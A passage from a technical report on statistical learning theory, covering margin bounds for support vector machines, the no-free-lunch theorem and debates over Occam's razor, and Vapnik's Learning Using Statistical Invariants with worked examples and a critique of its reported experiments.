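SRM requires the learner to fix its classes before seeing the sample, but whether a hyperplane has margin ρ depends on where the training cases lie. Burges reports that the original argument for support vector machines was known to be flawed for this reason, and cites Vapnik's 1995 book. He also points out that a new case may fall inside the strip, where the theorem on the VC dimension does not specify a label. If the rule gives every such case the same label, or counts each as an error, the VC dimension exceeds the theorem's limit. It stays within the limit if the rule declines to classify such cases and counts them as correct. Burges proved that SRM applies to classifiers of this last kind, but they are not support vector machines.

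Shawe-Taylor, Bartlett and colleagues (1998), in *Structural risk minimization over data-dependent hierarchies*, repaired the argument by extending SRM to hierarchies that the learner chooses in response to the data. For margins, the proof adapts the ghost sample, the imaginary second set of n cases. Let the class be the functions w·x with ‖w‖ ≤ 1, and let ρ be fixed for the moment. Let there also be a finite list of N functions such that, for every f in the class, some g on the list differs from f by less than ρ/2 at all 2n inputs of the two samples.

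Suppose that f separates the real sample with margin ρ but errs on e ghost cases. Then its neighbour g has y g(x) above ρ/2 on every real case, and below ρ/2 on those e ghost cases. All the cases on which g falls below ρ/2 are therefore in the ghost half. Random swaps between the two halves produce such an arrangement with probability at most 2^(−e). The union bound now runs over N functions, which leads to

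R(f) ≤ (2/n)(log₂ N + log₂(2/δ)).

The number log₂ N is at most of order (r²/ρ²)(ln n)². The proof needs only functions that are clearly right on the real sample, so it is enough to approximate them, and the bound does not depend on the dimension k. To let the data determine ρ, one proves the bound for ρ = r/2, r/4, r/8 and so on, giving each a share of δ, and then uses the largest of these values that the hyperplane attains.

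The resulting bound was valid but very loose, and according to Burges it was looser than VC bounds that were themselves poor. *PAC-Bayes & Margins* (2002) removed the factor (ln n)² and reduced constants of about 1,000 to 9 or 18. In *Robust Bounds on Generalization from the Margin Distribution*, Shawe-Taylor and Cristianini (1998) addressed the debate over whether the smallest margin is the right quantity, because a single mislabelled case can reduce it to zero even if the other cases don't change.

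A modern bound allows for such cases and follows from Rademacher complexity. For linear functions with ‖w‖ ≤ 1 this complexity is the average of ‖Σ σᵢxᵢ‖/n, where the σᵢ are coin tosses, and the coin-tossing argument above shows that it is at most r/√n. For a value of ρ fixed in advance, with probability at least 1 − δ,

R(f) ≤ (share of training cases with distance below ρ) + 2r/(ρ√n) + √(ln(1/δ)/2n).

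With r/ρ = 5, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the last two terms add up to 0.11. Trying several values of ρ only requires, again, dividing δ among them.

Leave-one-out arguments avoid the difficulty because they need no structure. Removing a case that is not a support vector and retraining does not change the hyperplane, which still classifies the removed case correctly. Only support vectors can be misclassified when left out, so the average risk after training on n − 1 cases is at most the average number of support vectors in a sample of n, divided by n. Burges admitted that he had not yet found a use for this result, since machines with fewer support vectors often made more errors.

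### Handwritten digits in the 1990s

Guyon and colleagues at AT&T Bell Laboratories tested these ideas on 1,200 images of handwritten digits, each 16 × 16 pixels, using half for training and half for testing. The table shows the test errors of their linear and quadratic classifiers.

| Method | Linear | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|
| No control of capacity | 12.7% | 3.3% |
| Weight decay | 6.3% | 1.5% |
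| Weight decay and slight blurring of the images | 5.0% | 0.8% |
| Weight decay and strong blurring | 4.3% | 1.3% |

The quadratic classifier had 66,049 weights and was trained on only 600 cases, yet it made far fewer errors than the linear one. With the best weight decay, its effective capacity was 196, by a formula that takes account of the data. The bound on the risk and the test error were smallest at the same strength of weight decay, which suggests that one could have tuned the classifier without test data. But error rates of 0.8 and 1.3 per cent on 600 images are about 5 and 8 errors, so differences between the best results may be due to chance.

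Burges ran a larger test on 28 × 28 images from the US standards institute NIST, with 10,000 for training and 60,000 for testing. He trained support vector machines with Gaussian kernels of different widths σ and computed a VC bound for each from the margin and the radius of the data. The bound was about a hundred times the test error, but in the case he plotted, both were smallest at the same σ. For the digits 2 to 9, the σ² that minimised the bound was within a factor of two of the one that minimised the test error. The leave-one-out bound was tighter but had no minimum in the range he tried, so it could not be used to choose σ. These results support using the VC bound to rank classes of functions, as SRM does, more than using it to predict error rates. They cover only one kind of data, and no theorem explains why such a loose bound should be smallest near the best σ.

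A plain support vector machine uses no prior knowledge about images. If someone shuffled the pixels in the same way in every image, many of these machines would give exactly the same results, while the best neural networks of the time would perform much worse. Bernhard Schölkopf, Burges and Vapnik added some of this knowledge by training a machine, shifting its support vectors slightly to make new examples, and training again. Support vector machines were also slow, because the rule compares each new case with every support vector. Burges and Schölkopf replaced the support vectors with a smaller set of computed vectors. Together with the shifted examples, this made the classifier 50 times faster on the NIST digits, while the error rose from 1.0 to 1.1 per cent. By 1998 others had applied support vector machines to face detection, speaker identification and text classification, and Burges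 found that in most cases they matched or clearly beat competing methods.

### Where kernel methods are used now

Neural networks have since replaced support vector machines in recognising images and speech and in processing text. One reason is that a kernel method in its basic form needs the value of K for every pair of training cases. A million cases have 10¹² pairs, and storing their values takes about 8 terabytes. The user also has to choose the kernel beforehand, whereas a network learns its own features from the data.

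Kernel methods are still used for samples of hundreds or thousands of cases, where training takes seconds and always finds the global minimum. Chemists and biologists apply them to molecules and protein sequences, with kernels that compare graphs or strings. Gaussian processes use a kernel to specify how strongly an unknown function's values at two points are correlated, and they attach an uncertainty to each prediction. Engineers use them to decide which expensive experiment to run next, and geologists to estimate ore grades between boreholes. Statisticians use kernels to test whether two samples come from the same distribution, by comparing the mean of Φ(x) in each. Vapnik kept the reproducing kernel Hilbert space in his later theory but changed the conditions the function must satisfy.

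## What justifies restricting the function class

Every method described so far, from ERM over threshold rules to support vector machines, starts from a set of functions that someone chose before seeing the data. The no-free-lunch theorem shows that no learner can avoid this choice and still do well on every problem, which raises the question of what can justify choosing one class over another.

### Every learner fails somewhere

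Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014) prove a version of the theorem in *Understanding Machine Learning*. For any two-label learner and any sample size n up to half the number of possible inputs, there is a distribution for which some function f has R(f) = 0, but the learner, with probability at least 1/7 over the training sample, returns a function with risk at least 1/8.

The proof uses the earlier argument that no learner succeeds if the VC dimension is infinite. There are 2n equally likely inputs, and a sample of n examples misses at least n of them. For any missed input v, the 2^(2n) possible labellings can be paired so that the two in each pair differ only at v. Both labellings in a pair give the learner the same training set, so it returns the same function for both, and that function is wrong at v for exactly one of them. The learner therefore errs on half of the missed inputs on average,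 so its risk, averaged over all labellings, is at least 1/4. For at least one labelling, the risk is at least this average, and that labelling serves as f in the theorem.

The fractions 1/7 and 1/8 follow from this average. Let q be the probability that the risk is at least 1/8. The risk never exceeds 1, so its average is at most q + (1 − q)/8. This bound reaches 1/4 only if q is at least 1/7. Hirata (2025), in *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning*, formalised the theorem so that a computer can check the proof.

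The lower bound on the average risk rises when the sample covers less of the domain. If there are at least k times as many inputs as training cases, the bound rises from 1/4 to 1/2 − 1/(2k). For example, twenty yes-or-no features give 1,048,576 possible inputs, which is more than 100 times a sample of 10,000 training cases. With k = 100, for every learner there is a labelling on which its average risk is at least 0.495.

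The no-free-lunch theorem does not contradict Stone's theorem that a nearest-neighbour vote approaches the Bayes risk for every distribution. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf explain that consistency concerns the limit of large n for a fixed distribution, whereas the no-free-lunch theorem concerns a distribution chosen after n is fixed.

An older version, due to David Wolpert, concerns averages instead of worst cases. Averaged over all labellings, every learner errs on half of the inputs it has not seen, so the nearest-neighbour rule does no better on new inputs than a rule that always gives the opposite answer. This average counts every labelling equally, and the vast majority look like the results of coin tosses. If the labels really came from coin tosses, the known ones would carry no information about the others, so learning would be impossible.

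### Guarantees relative to a class

The proof works because any labelling of the 2n inputs may be the true one. If the true function must belong to F, only the labellings that F produces are possible, so the proof works only if F shatters 2n inputs. If F has finite VC dimension d, it cannot do this when n exceeds d/2.

Restricting the choice to F can exclude every accurate rule, because the true rule may not be in F. Suppose the inputs are the numbers from 1 to 1,000, all equally likely, and the label is 1 for even numbers and 0 for odd ones. Threshold rules have d = 1, so ERM quickly comes close to the best of them, but the best one is wrong on 49.9 per cent of cases. A class that contains the rule "answer 1 for even numbers" would do far better on this problem and worse on others.

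In the first part of *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, the philosopher Tom Sterkenburg calls guarantees like the one for ERM model-relative, a term from his earlier work with Peter Grünwald. ERM takes a sample and a function class as inputs, and for every class of finite VC dimension it is guaranteed a risk close to the best in that class. With the class fixed, ERM is an ordinary learner, and like every other learner it fails on some distributions. The no-free-lunch theorem is therefore compatible with the guarantee for ERM, but it rules out an absolute justification for any particular class.

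The computer scientist Pedro Domingos used this point in the 1990s against Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations. For every domain where the simpler rule predicts better, there is another where the more complex one does, and the bounds do not help anyone choose the class. Sterkenburg accepts both observations, but tries to defend simplicity without an absolute justification.

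### The argument for a simple class

The 2026 continuation of his paper restates this core argument with two premises:

1. Anyone who wants training error to indicate true error, and ERM to find nearly the best function in the class, must keep the class simple.
2. One should aim to have these guarantees.

The conclusion is that anyone who wants the guarantees should keep the function class simple, meaning that its VC dimension is low. This is a means-ends argument and does not depend on the truth being simple.

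The premise that the guarantees require a simple class rests on the fundamental theorem. Under this theorem, ERM has the guarantees for every distribution only if the VC dimension d is finite. In the theorem's quantitative form, the number of cases needed to come within ε of the best function's error, with probability at least 1 − δ, is (d + ln(1/δ))/ε² up to constant factors. With δ = 0.05, moving from lines in the plane (d = 3) to polynomials of degree 5 (d = 21) raises this number about fourfold.

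The premise that one should want the guarantees is weaker, as Sterkenburg says. If the guarantees were all that mattered, the best choice would be a class with a single function, which has VC dimension 0 and leaves nothing to learn. Designers avoid this by using their knowledge of the problem to choose a class that plausibly contains a good function, which usually means a richer class. The theorem bounds only the estimation error, so the designer has to judge the approximation error informally.

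If the designer knows little, the class must be large, and the guarantees may be too weak to be useful. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues cited a reduced VC dimension as one reason to limit the free parameters of a network that read handwritten digits. Practitioners have since moved to very rich classes, and Sterkenburg concedes that the advice to keep the class simple may no longer be relevant to deep learning.

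He also grants that the guarantees apply before the sample is drawn. A bound with δ = 0.05 holds for at least 95 per cent of samples, but this does not mean that the rule learned from a particular sample has a 95 per cent probability of being good. Inferring the second from the first requires a further principle, such as Ronald Fisher's reasoning that either the rule is good or something rare has happened.

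Sterkenburg sides with philosophers such as Charles Peirce and Isaac Levi, who start from people's existing beliefs and ask how to improve them. On that view, a guarantee relative to a class is useful because the class can express those beliefs. This does not answer someone who doubts that past cases tell us anything about future ones.

### What "simple" means

Occam's razor usually concerns individual explanations, but the VC dimension is a property of a whole class of functions. The 1964 bound for a thousand rules and 700 cases doesn't depend on how long each rule is. In 1978, after deriving similar results for rules with short descriptions, Judea Pearl remarked that simplicity was incidental to his analysis, and that any other set with the same number of rules would have given identical results. The core argument therefore gives no reason to prefer the simpler of two functions in the same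 class when both fit the data equally well.

Gilbert Harman and Sanjeev Kulkarni go further and deny that the VC dimension measures simplicity at all. Their main example is the family of sine curves, which has only one parameter and which many people would call simple, but which has infinite VC dimension. In their 2007 book they describe SRM as balancing fit against "something else". Vapnik's view is similar. Sterkenburg reports that Vapnik, in his 1998 book, took Occam's razor to favour the explanation with the fewest free parameters, found no support for this in the theory, and called the principle "misleading".

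Sterkenburg replies that a class able to fit almost any data is complex in an ordinary sense, and that this sense is more robust than the alternatives. Rewriting a formula with more or fewer parameters, or changing the coordinates so that a smooth curve looks jagged, does not change which labellings a class can produce. The VC dimension does change if one redefines what counts as a case. In Daniel Steel's example, merging observations into pairs lowers d but also halves the sample size, so the scientist gains nothing.

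This part of the dispute is largely about the meaning of "simple". Harman, Kulkarni, Vapnik and Sterkenburg agree that the bounds depend on capacity and that capacity can differ from the number of parameters. If we accept Sterkenburg's use of "simple", the theory supports a version of Occam's razor, though a weaker one than people who cite the principle usually mean.

### Popper and falsifiability

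Karl Popper argued in 1934 that a theory is scientific only if observations could refute it. He equated simplicity with falsifiability, which offers another way to interpret the VC dimension. If F shatters a set of inputs, no labels on those inputs can refute the claim that some function in F fits. Vapnik discussed Popper's principle in his 1989 paper on induction. *Popper, Falsification and the VC-dimension*, by Corfield, Schölkopf and Vapnik, reports that Vapnik named Popper's work as an important inspiration for the theory in his 1995 book.

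Popper defined the dimension of a theory as the largest number d such that no d observations can refute it. *Falsificationism and Statistical Learning Theory* (2009) finds that this differs from the VC dimension, because Popper's definition requires every set of d observations to be consistent with the theory, while the VC dimension requires only that some set of d inputs be shattered.

Lines in the plane have a VC dimension of 3. Their Popper dimension is 2, because three points in a row, labelled +, − and +, are enough to refute the claim that a line separates the classes. Hyperplanes in k coordinates have a VC dimension of k + 1, but their Popper dimension stays at 2 however large k is. The amount of data a learner needs grows with k, so Popper's dimension cannot replace the VC dimension d in the bounds.

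Popper did not apply his definition consistently. He gave the theory that planets move in ellipses a dimension of five, but three positions in a straight line would refute it, so by his definition the dimension is two. He also described sine oscillations as simple without asking how many points would refute them.

Corfield and colleagues consider a more charitable reading, in which Popper had in mind a different activity from statistical learning. Suppose the theory is that a plane separates men from women by weight, height and waist size. A statistical learner samples people at random, while Popper's scientist looks for counterexamples. After finding a woman of 60 kg, 160 cm and 80 cm and a man of 70 kg, 170 cm and 90 cm, the scientist searches for a woman of 80 kg, 180 cm and 100 cm, whose measurements lie on the same straight line and would refute the theory. Such a case matters to someone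 who can choose the observations, but if measurements vary continuously, random sampling practically never produces three points on a line.

The authors conclude that only a generous interpretation can clear Popper of serious mistakes, and that nothing suggests he saw the need for such an interpretation. They also argue that because he refused to say that passing tests makes a theory more probable, he could not explain why people rightly trust astronomers' predictions of the next eclipse. They suggest that a bound on future error might have suited him because it concerns the accuracy of a theory's predictions and assigns no probability to its truth. In a follow-up, *On the relations and differences between Popper dimension, exclusion dimension and VC-dimension*, Seldin and Schölkopf (2013) again found a clear general connection between falsifiability and overfitting, but significant differences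 in the technical details.

### Trading fit against simplicity

The core argument is little help to someone who wants a class of infinite VC dimension, such as all polynomial classifiers. Sterkenburg (2026) argues that in this case one should trade fit for simplicity, as SRM does by adding a penalty for capacity to the training error. As in the core argument, the reason is that one should want SRM's guarantees, and one must make this trade to have them for a rich class.

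Sterkenburg admits that he has not fully proved that the trade is necessary. He does prove that ERM, which makes no such trade, fails on every class of infinite VC dimension. No sample size is large enough to bring its risk close to that of a given function g in the class under every distribution. For any large sample size n, the class shatters some set of 2n inputs, and we can make these equally likely and let each label agree with g two thirds of the time. Many inputs will appear only once in the sample, and about a third of those will have the wrong label. Because the class can fit any labels on these inputs, ERM reproduces the wrong ones. With probability above 1/45, its risk exceeds that of g by at least 1/48.

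Other methods might have similar guarantees without a penalty on capacity, and Sterkenburg names cross-validation as a candidate. Testing on held-out cases is a clearer candidate, because the bound for a finite class covers it and the learner never compares capacities. Sterkenburg suggests that if cross-validation turns out to behave like SRM, the conclusion might have to be weakened to advice to proceed as if one were trading fit for simplicity.

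To show that SRM's guarantees are worth having, he compares how much SRM can gain with how much it can lose. Suppose SRM gives each of 100 nested classes, with VC dimensions 1 to 100, an equal share of δ = 0.05, which is 0.0005. The error term for a class of dimension d is proportional to the square root of d + ln(1/δ), where SRM uses 0.0005 for δ and ERM uses the full 0.05. The table compares SRM with ERM over the largest class.

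| VC dimension of the smallest class with the best function | SRM's error term, as a multiple of ERM's |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.29 |
| 25 | 0.56 |
| 50 | 0.75 |
| 75 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.02 |

The guarantee improves if the best function lies in any of the first 95 classes, greatly so for the early ones, and worsens by at most 2 per cent if it lies in one of the last five. Grünwald calls this kind of reasoning luckiness. It is a reason to use SRM even if you have no opinion on whether the truth is simple.

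Falco Bargagli Stoffi and colleagues had drawn a less favourable conclusion in 2022. They compared SRM over a simple and a complex class with ERM over both classes together, and derived upper bounds on the number of cases needed to pick a function from the right class. The bound was better for SRM when the truth was in the simple class, and better for ERM when it was in the complex one. They concluded that a preference for simplicity can help or hinder learning. Sterkenburg answers that a worse upper bound does not show that SRM learns more slowly. He agrees that the guarantees depend on how one divides the class. The gain is smaller with only two classes. In the earlier comparison of lines with quadratic rules, the error term for δ = 0.05 is 14 per cent smaller if a line is best and 4 per cent larger if not.

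Sterkenburg notes that the comparison with ERM doesn't help if ERM's bound was already useless, since a bound 2 per cent worse is useless too. He therefore relies on the other guarantee, that training error indicates true error. This guarantee is tight for a function from an early class, so the user learns whether the function is good. If SRM picks a function from a late class, this suggests that the ordering suited the problem badly. Either way, the user knows whether to continue or start again.

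However, a user who redraws the classes in light of the sample needs new cases for the guarantee to apply, because the bounds hold only for classes fixed before the sample is drawn. Sterkenburg uses this rule against a well-known puzzle, in which someone looks at the data, puts a function that fits them perfectly into a class of its own, and claims that SRM would have selected it.

### Facts about the domain

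The philosopher John Norton holds that inductive inferences are justified by facts about the subject matter, not by a general rule. In his view, appeals to simplicity stand in for such facts. When scientists fit curves, they rely on assumptions about how errors arise, on a way of writing the curves that suits the process, and on an ordering that puts the stronger or more probable processes first. For example, if a label depends on the time of day, the daily repetition is a reason to start with rules built from a 24-hour cycle rather than polynomials in time. The cyclic rules will fit many days of data with few terms, while polynomials would need a very high degree.

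Sterkenburg replies that SRM is a strategy, and that a strategy can be clever or foolish but not true or false. Its guarantees hold for every distribution and for any ordering fixed in advance. The reply answers the charge that using SRM means assuming a simple world, but it does not explain why ordering polynomials by degree should work better than ordering them in some bizarre way, since both orderings have guarantees of the same form. Sterkenburg accepts that the guarantees are stronger when the ordering matches the truth, and Norton's account seems right on that point.

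Some facts that justify a restriction may hold across many domains. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf report the common complaint that worst-case bounds depend on strange distributions that never occur in practice. In 2023, Micah Goldblum and colleagues made this complaint more precise using compressibility. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to label 1,000 inputs but fewer than 2⁹⁰¹ descriptions of at most 900 bits, so fewer than one labelling in 2⁹⁹ can be compressed by even 100 bits. An average over all labellings is therefore almost entirely an average over patternless ones, whereas real data sets are usually highly compressible. Goldblum and colleagues found that networks designed for images could also compress data from unrelated fields. They argue that one learner with a general preference for compressible patterns can do well on most problems people have in practice.

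According to this reply, the theorem is true but not relevant. The reply also amounts to a restriction of the function class. Fewer than 2¹⁰¹ rules have a description of at most 100 bits in a language fixed in advance. By the bound for finite classes, any such rule that fits 10,000 training cases perfectly has a risk of at most 0.0073, with probability 0.95, however many inputs are possible. Finding such a rule may take enormous computation, and the guarantee is of no use if no short rule fits. Whether a short rule fits is the kind of fact Norton has in mind, and the evidence for it comes from the data sets researchers have collected so far.

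## Vapnik's statistical invariants

Facts about a domain can justify restricting the function class, but Vapnik's theory of the 1990s has no step at which the learner uses them. His later theory adds such a step. In 2019 Vapnik divided learning into two selection problems. First, the learner uses the training data to pick an admissible set from a much wider set of functions. Then comes the familiar task of choosing the function in that set with the smallest expected loss. Vapnik and Izmailov (2019), in *Rethinking Statistical Learning Theory*, call the method Learning Using Statistical Invariants (LUSI). An invariant here is an average that the learned function must reproduce, and the researcher chooses which averages to require.

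### Strong and weak convergence

LUSI estimates f₀(x) = P(y = 1|x), the probability that input x has label 1, and predicts 1 where the estimate is above one half. As the sample grows, an estimate f can converge to f₀ strongly or weakly. In strong convergence, the average of (f(x) − f₀(x))² goes to zero. In weak convergence, the average of φ(x)f(x) approaches the average of φ(x)f₀(x) for every function φ with a finite average square.

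Strong convergence implies weak convergence, because

(E[φ(x)(f(x) − f₀(x))])² ≤ E[φ(x)²] · E[(f(x) − f₀(x))²].

Weak convergence does not imply strong convergence. Suppose that inputs lie evenly between 0 and 1, that f₀ is one half everywhere, and that the k-th estimate is ½ + ½ sin(2πkx). For φ(x) = x, the average of φ(x)f₀(x) is 0.25. With the k-th estimate in place of f₀, the average is 0.170 for k = 1 and 0.242 for k = 10, and it approaches 0.25 as k grows. The same happens for any other φ, because the waves become so short that their crests and troughs cancel. Yet the average squared difference between the estimate and f₀ is 1/8 for every k. Weak convergence does imply strong convergence if the estimates all belong to a compact set, which rules out ever faster oscillation. For the usual kernels on a bounded region, limiting the length ‖f‖ in the kernel space keeps the estimates in such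 a set.

Vapnik argues that older methods use only the strong mode. He describes a theory that uses both modes as complete, because a Hilbert space has no others. But a learner cannot impose the equality of averages for every φ. If all the training inputs are different, imposing it on the sample would force f to reproduce every label, which is memorising. LUSI therefore imposes it for only a small number of functions φ, called predicates.

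### The equalities that predicates impose

For predicates φ₁, …, φ_m, the admissible functions are those that satisfy

Σ φₖ(xᵢ) f(xᵢ) = Σ φₖ(xᵢ) yᵢ for k = 1, …, m,

where the sums run over the training cases. Vapnik compares this to the duck test. An admissible function identifies an animal as a duck if it looks, swims and quacks like one, and each predicate is one such check. With φ(x) = 1, the predicted number of cases with label 1 must equal the actual number. With φ(x) = x, the inputs weighted by their predicted probabilities must add up to the same total as the inputs with label 1. If both equalities hold, the predicted centre of mass of that class is also right. Products of pairs of coordinates do the same for its covariances. For images, Vapnik suggests the coefficients of a cosine expansion, which describe coarse patterns of light and dark.

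An ordinary training case is a special kind of predicate. If φ equals 1 at xᵢ and 0 at all the other training inputs, the equality reduces to f(xᵢ) = yᵢ. Vapnik uses this in a version of the support vector machine that penalises absolute errors and treats each predicate as an additional training case with its own weight.

Take four cases with x = 0, 1, 2, 3 and y = 0, 0, 1, 1. The predicate 1 requires the four predictions to sum to 2. The predicate x requires Σ x f(x) to equal 2 + 3 = 5. For a linear function f(x) = b + wx these conditions are

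4b + 6w = 2 and 6b + 14w = 5,

and their only solution is b = −0.1, w = 0.4. The predictions are −0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.1, and cutting them at one half gives all four labels correctly.

This function is the least-squares line. Least squares sets the derivatives of Σ (yᵢ − b − wxᵢ)² to zero, and the two resulting equations, called the normal equations, are the invariants for 1 and x. Any linear model fitted by least squares without a penalty satisfies the invariants for all its features. Predicates can therefore change a linear fit only if they differ from the features or if a penalty has moved the fit away from least squares.

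The same two predicates are much stricter for functions with values between 0 and 1, such as probabilities. Four such values that sum to 2 can have an x-weighted sum of 5 only if they are 0, 0, 1 and 1. The line can satisfy both predicates with different values because two of its predictions, −0.1 and 1.1, are outside this range.

### Do more predicates mean a smaller class?

According to Vapnik, adding features raises the VC dimension of the set of functions, while adding predicates lowers that of the admissible set. In the example, linear functions have two free parameters. The predicate 1 leaves one of them free, and adding the predicate x leaves none. A third predicate that equals 1 for x ≥ 2 and 0 elsewhere would require f(2) + f(3) = 2, but the line determined by the first two gives 1.8, so no linear function satisfies all three. Vapnik therefore also has an approximate version, which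 penalises violations instead of forbidding them.

The count is correct for a given sample, but VC bounds need a class that is fixed before anyone sees the labels. With the predicates 1 and x, the admissible set is a single line that varies with the sample, so the candidates over all samples are again all the lines. This method is ordinary least squares, and it has the overfitting risk of a two-parameter learner. A useful bound for LUSI would need an argument like the one Shawe-Taylor and colleagues supplied for margins, which also depend on the data.

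The exact equalities can exclude the true function. In the ten-case sample from the start of the report, the true probabilities were 0.1 for the five cases with x = 1, 0.8 for the three with x = 2 and 0.3 for the two with x = 3. These probabilities add up to 3.5, but only two cases had the label 1. The true function therefore fails the invariant for φ = 1, although the sample is not unusual, since the number of 1s has a standard deviation of about 1.2.

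Both difficulties come from taking the right-hand side of the equality from the training labels. *Learning using granularity statistical invariants for classification* notes that the definition assumes the average is known, while applications use the sample's value instead. If a health registry shows that 10 per cent of a population has a disease, a doctor could require the predictions to average 0.10 even if a sample of 100 people contains 14 patients. This constraint would add information that the sample lacks and would not depend on the labels.

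Vapnik's earlier method for adding information beyond the labels was learning with privileged information. Each training case comes with extra data that won't be available when the trained model is used, such as a pathologist's report attached to a biopsy image, and the learner can use this data to judge which cases are hard. ML Anthology's *Vapnik, Vladimir* lists papers on the method from 2010, 2015 and 2016. The 2016 paper connects it with distillation, in which one model is trained on another's outputs.

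### The V-matrix

LUSI also changes the loss. With f₀ as above, the average squared loss of f is

E[(y − f₀(x))²] + E[(f₀(x) − f(x))²] + 2E[(y − f₀(x))(f₀(x) − f(x))].

Vapnik objects that minimising the squared loss minimises the last two terms together, although only the middle term measures the distance from f to the truth. This does no harm under the true distribution, where the average of y at each input x is f₀(x) and the last term is therefore zero. On a sample the last term is usually not zero, and a flexible f can make it negative by following the noise in the labels.

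His alternative starts from the definition of conditional probability, f(x)p(x) = p(x, y = 1), where p denotes a density. Estimating both densities and dividing would be difficult. Instead, one multiplies both sides by a function G(x − x′), for example a bell curve, and integrates:

∫ G(x − x′) f(x′) dP(x′) = ∫ G(x − x′) dP(x′, y = 1).

The unknown distributions now appear only inside integrals, and the sample gives estimates of these:

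(1/n) Σ G(x − xᵢ) f(xᵢ) = (1/n) Σ G(x − xᵢ) yᵢ.

Vapnik and Izmailov (2015), in *V-Matrix Method of Solving Statistical Inference Problems*, treat this as an ill-posed problem, in which a small change in the data can change the solution greatly. Both sides are functions of x, and f should make them as close as possible. Their difference, apart from the factor 1/n, is Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)G(x − xᵢ). Squaring it and integrating over x with a weighting μ gives

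Σᵢ Σⱼ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))(yⱼ − f(xⱼ)) v(xᵢ, xⱼ), where v(xᵢ, xⱼ) = ∫ G(x − xᵢ)G(x − xⱼ) dμ(x).

The numbers v(xᵢ, xⱼ) form the V-matrix. If V is the identity matrix I, the expression is the ordinary sum of squared errors. Otherwise errors at neighbouring inputs interact. Suppose two cases lie close together, with v = 1 for each case with itself and 0.9 for the pair. Errors of 0.3 and 0.3 give a loss of 0.342, while errors of 0.3 and −0.3 give 0.018. Least squares gives 0.18 for both. With the V-matrix, the loss is therefore lower when errors cancel among neighbours, which label noise tends to produce, and higher when a function is too low over a whole region.

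In the four-case example, let G be 1 for inputs at most 1 apart and 0 otherwise, and let μ be the distribution of the training inputs. Then v(xᵢ, xⱼ) is a quarter of the number of training inputs that lie within 1 of both xᵢ and xⱼ. The line that minimises the new expression is −0.16 + 0.44x, slightly steeper than the least-squares line. Its predictions still sum to 2, but Σ x f(x) is 5.2, so it violates the invariant for x. Imposing both invariants gives the least-squares line, −0.1 + 0.4x, again, whatever V is, because no other line satisfies both.

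### The solution in a kernel space

In a space with kernel K, the best function has the form f(x) = Σ aᵢ K(xᵢ, x). Write K also for the matrix of kernel values between training cases, a for the vector of coefficients, Y for the labels and u = Ka for the predictions. The squared length of f is aᵀKa. Without predicates, the task is to minimise

(Ka − Y)ᵀV(Ka − Y) + γ aᵀKa,

where γ > 0 sets the strength of the penalty. Setting the derivative to zero gives K[V(Ka − Y) + γa] = 0, which holds if

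a_V = (VK + γI)⁻¹VY.

Now add the invariants. Let Φₛ be the list of values of predicate φₛ on the training inputs, so that the invariant reads ΦₛᵀKa = ΦₛᵀY. Attaching a multiplier μₛ to each invariant adds Σ μₛΦₛ inside the square bracket, and the solution becomes

a = a_V − Σ μₛaₛ, where aₛ = (VK + γI)⁻¹Φₛ.

The multipliers follow from the m linear equations that one gets by putting this a back into the invariants. The approximate version adds the squared violations to the loss. Since (Φₛᵀ(u − Y))² = (u − Y)ᵀΦₛΦₛᵀ(u − Y), it only replaces V with

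M = (1 − τ)V + τP, where P = (1/m) Σ ΦₛΦₛᵀ,

and the coefficients are (MK + γI)⁻¹MY. The number τ, between 0 and 1, is the weight of the predicates.

The formula gives another way to check the claim about capacity. Each predicate contributes a function built from aₛ, with a coefficient μₛ that depends on the labels. Statisticians measure the flexibility of such a fit by its effective number of parameters, which is how much each prediction moves when its own label rises by one, summed over the cases. Take the four cases and let f be a constant c that minimises Σ (yᵢ − c)² + 4c². Then c is the sum of the labels divided by 8, which is 0.25, and the effective number of parameters is 4 × 1/8 = 0.5. The predicate 1 forces the predictions to sum to 2, as the labels do, so c becomes the sum of the labels divided by 4, and the effective number of parameters rises to 1. In general, when V = I, adding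 m exact invariants never lowers this number and can raise it by up to m. The invariants remove the penalty's pull in the directions the researcher has chosen. This can be valuable, because the researcher can then smooth heavily in other directions, but it makes the fit respond more to the labels.

### The changed backward step

A neural network trained by backpropagation computes an output uᵢ for each training case, sends the errors eᵢ = yᵢ − uᵢ back through its layers, and adjusts the weights. With the loss (Y − u)ᵀM(Y − u), the only change is that the network sends back Me instead of the error vector e.

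Suppose V = I, the only predicate is φ = 1, and τ = 0.05. For each case, the network then propagates back 0.95 times that case's error plus 0.05 times the sum of all the errors. If four cases have errors 0.4, −0.1, 0.3 and 0.2, the sum is 0.8 and the propagated values are 0.42, −0.055, 0.325 and 0.23. The output for the second case was too high, so training still lowers it, but by less, because the outputs were too low overall.

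### Vapnik's experiments

Vapnik's 2020 slides compare LUSI, using both the V-matrix and invariants, with a support vector machine on four public data sets. The data sets cover diabetes, gamma rays recorded by a telescope (MAGIC), breast cancer recurrence (WPBC) and customers' responses to a bank's marketing.

| Data set | Error, SVM | Error, LUSI | Training cases | Features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
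| Diabetes | 25.94% | 22.73% | 562 | 8 |
| MAGIC | 19.03% | 15.10% | 1,005 | 10 |
| WPBC | 25.48% | 23.02% | 134 | 33 |
| Bank Marketing | 12.06% | 10.58% | 445 | 16 |

He also varied the sample size. On Diabetes, LUSI with 151 cases had an error of 24.56 per cent, lower than the support vector machine's 25.43 per cent with 612. On MAGIC, LUSI with 242 cases had an error of 17.35 per cent, lower than the support vector machine's 18.03 per cent with 1,903. These figures are the best support for his claim that LUSI needs fewer examples to reach the same performance.

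The tables have no error bars. The public Diabetes file has 768 patients, so 562 training cases leave 206 for testing, and the gap of 3.2 points amounts to about seven patients. The standard error of one error rate on 206 cases is 3 points. Averaging over several random splits would reduce it, but the slides do not give the number of splits. The difference between two methods on the same patients is also more stable than either error rate. On MAGIC, the support vector machine's error rose from 20.51 to 20.93 per cent when the sample grew from 242 to 491 cases, which gives a rough idea of the noise. The gaps of three to five points on MAGIC are much larger than that.

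The baselines are weak. About 24 per cent of the patients in the public WPBC data had a recurrence, so always predicting none gives an error rate of about 24 per cent, which is better than the support vector machine's and within a point of LUSI's. In the bank data about 11.6 per cent of customers accepted the offer, so always answering "no" also beats the support vector machine, and LUSI improves on it by about one point.

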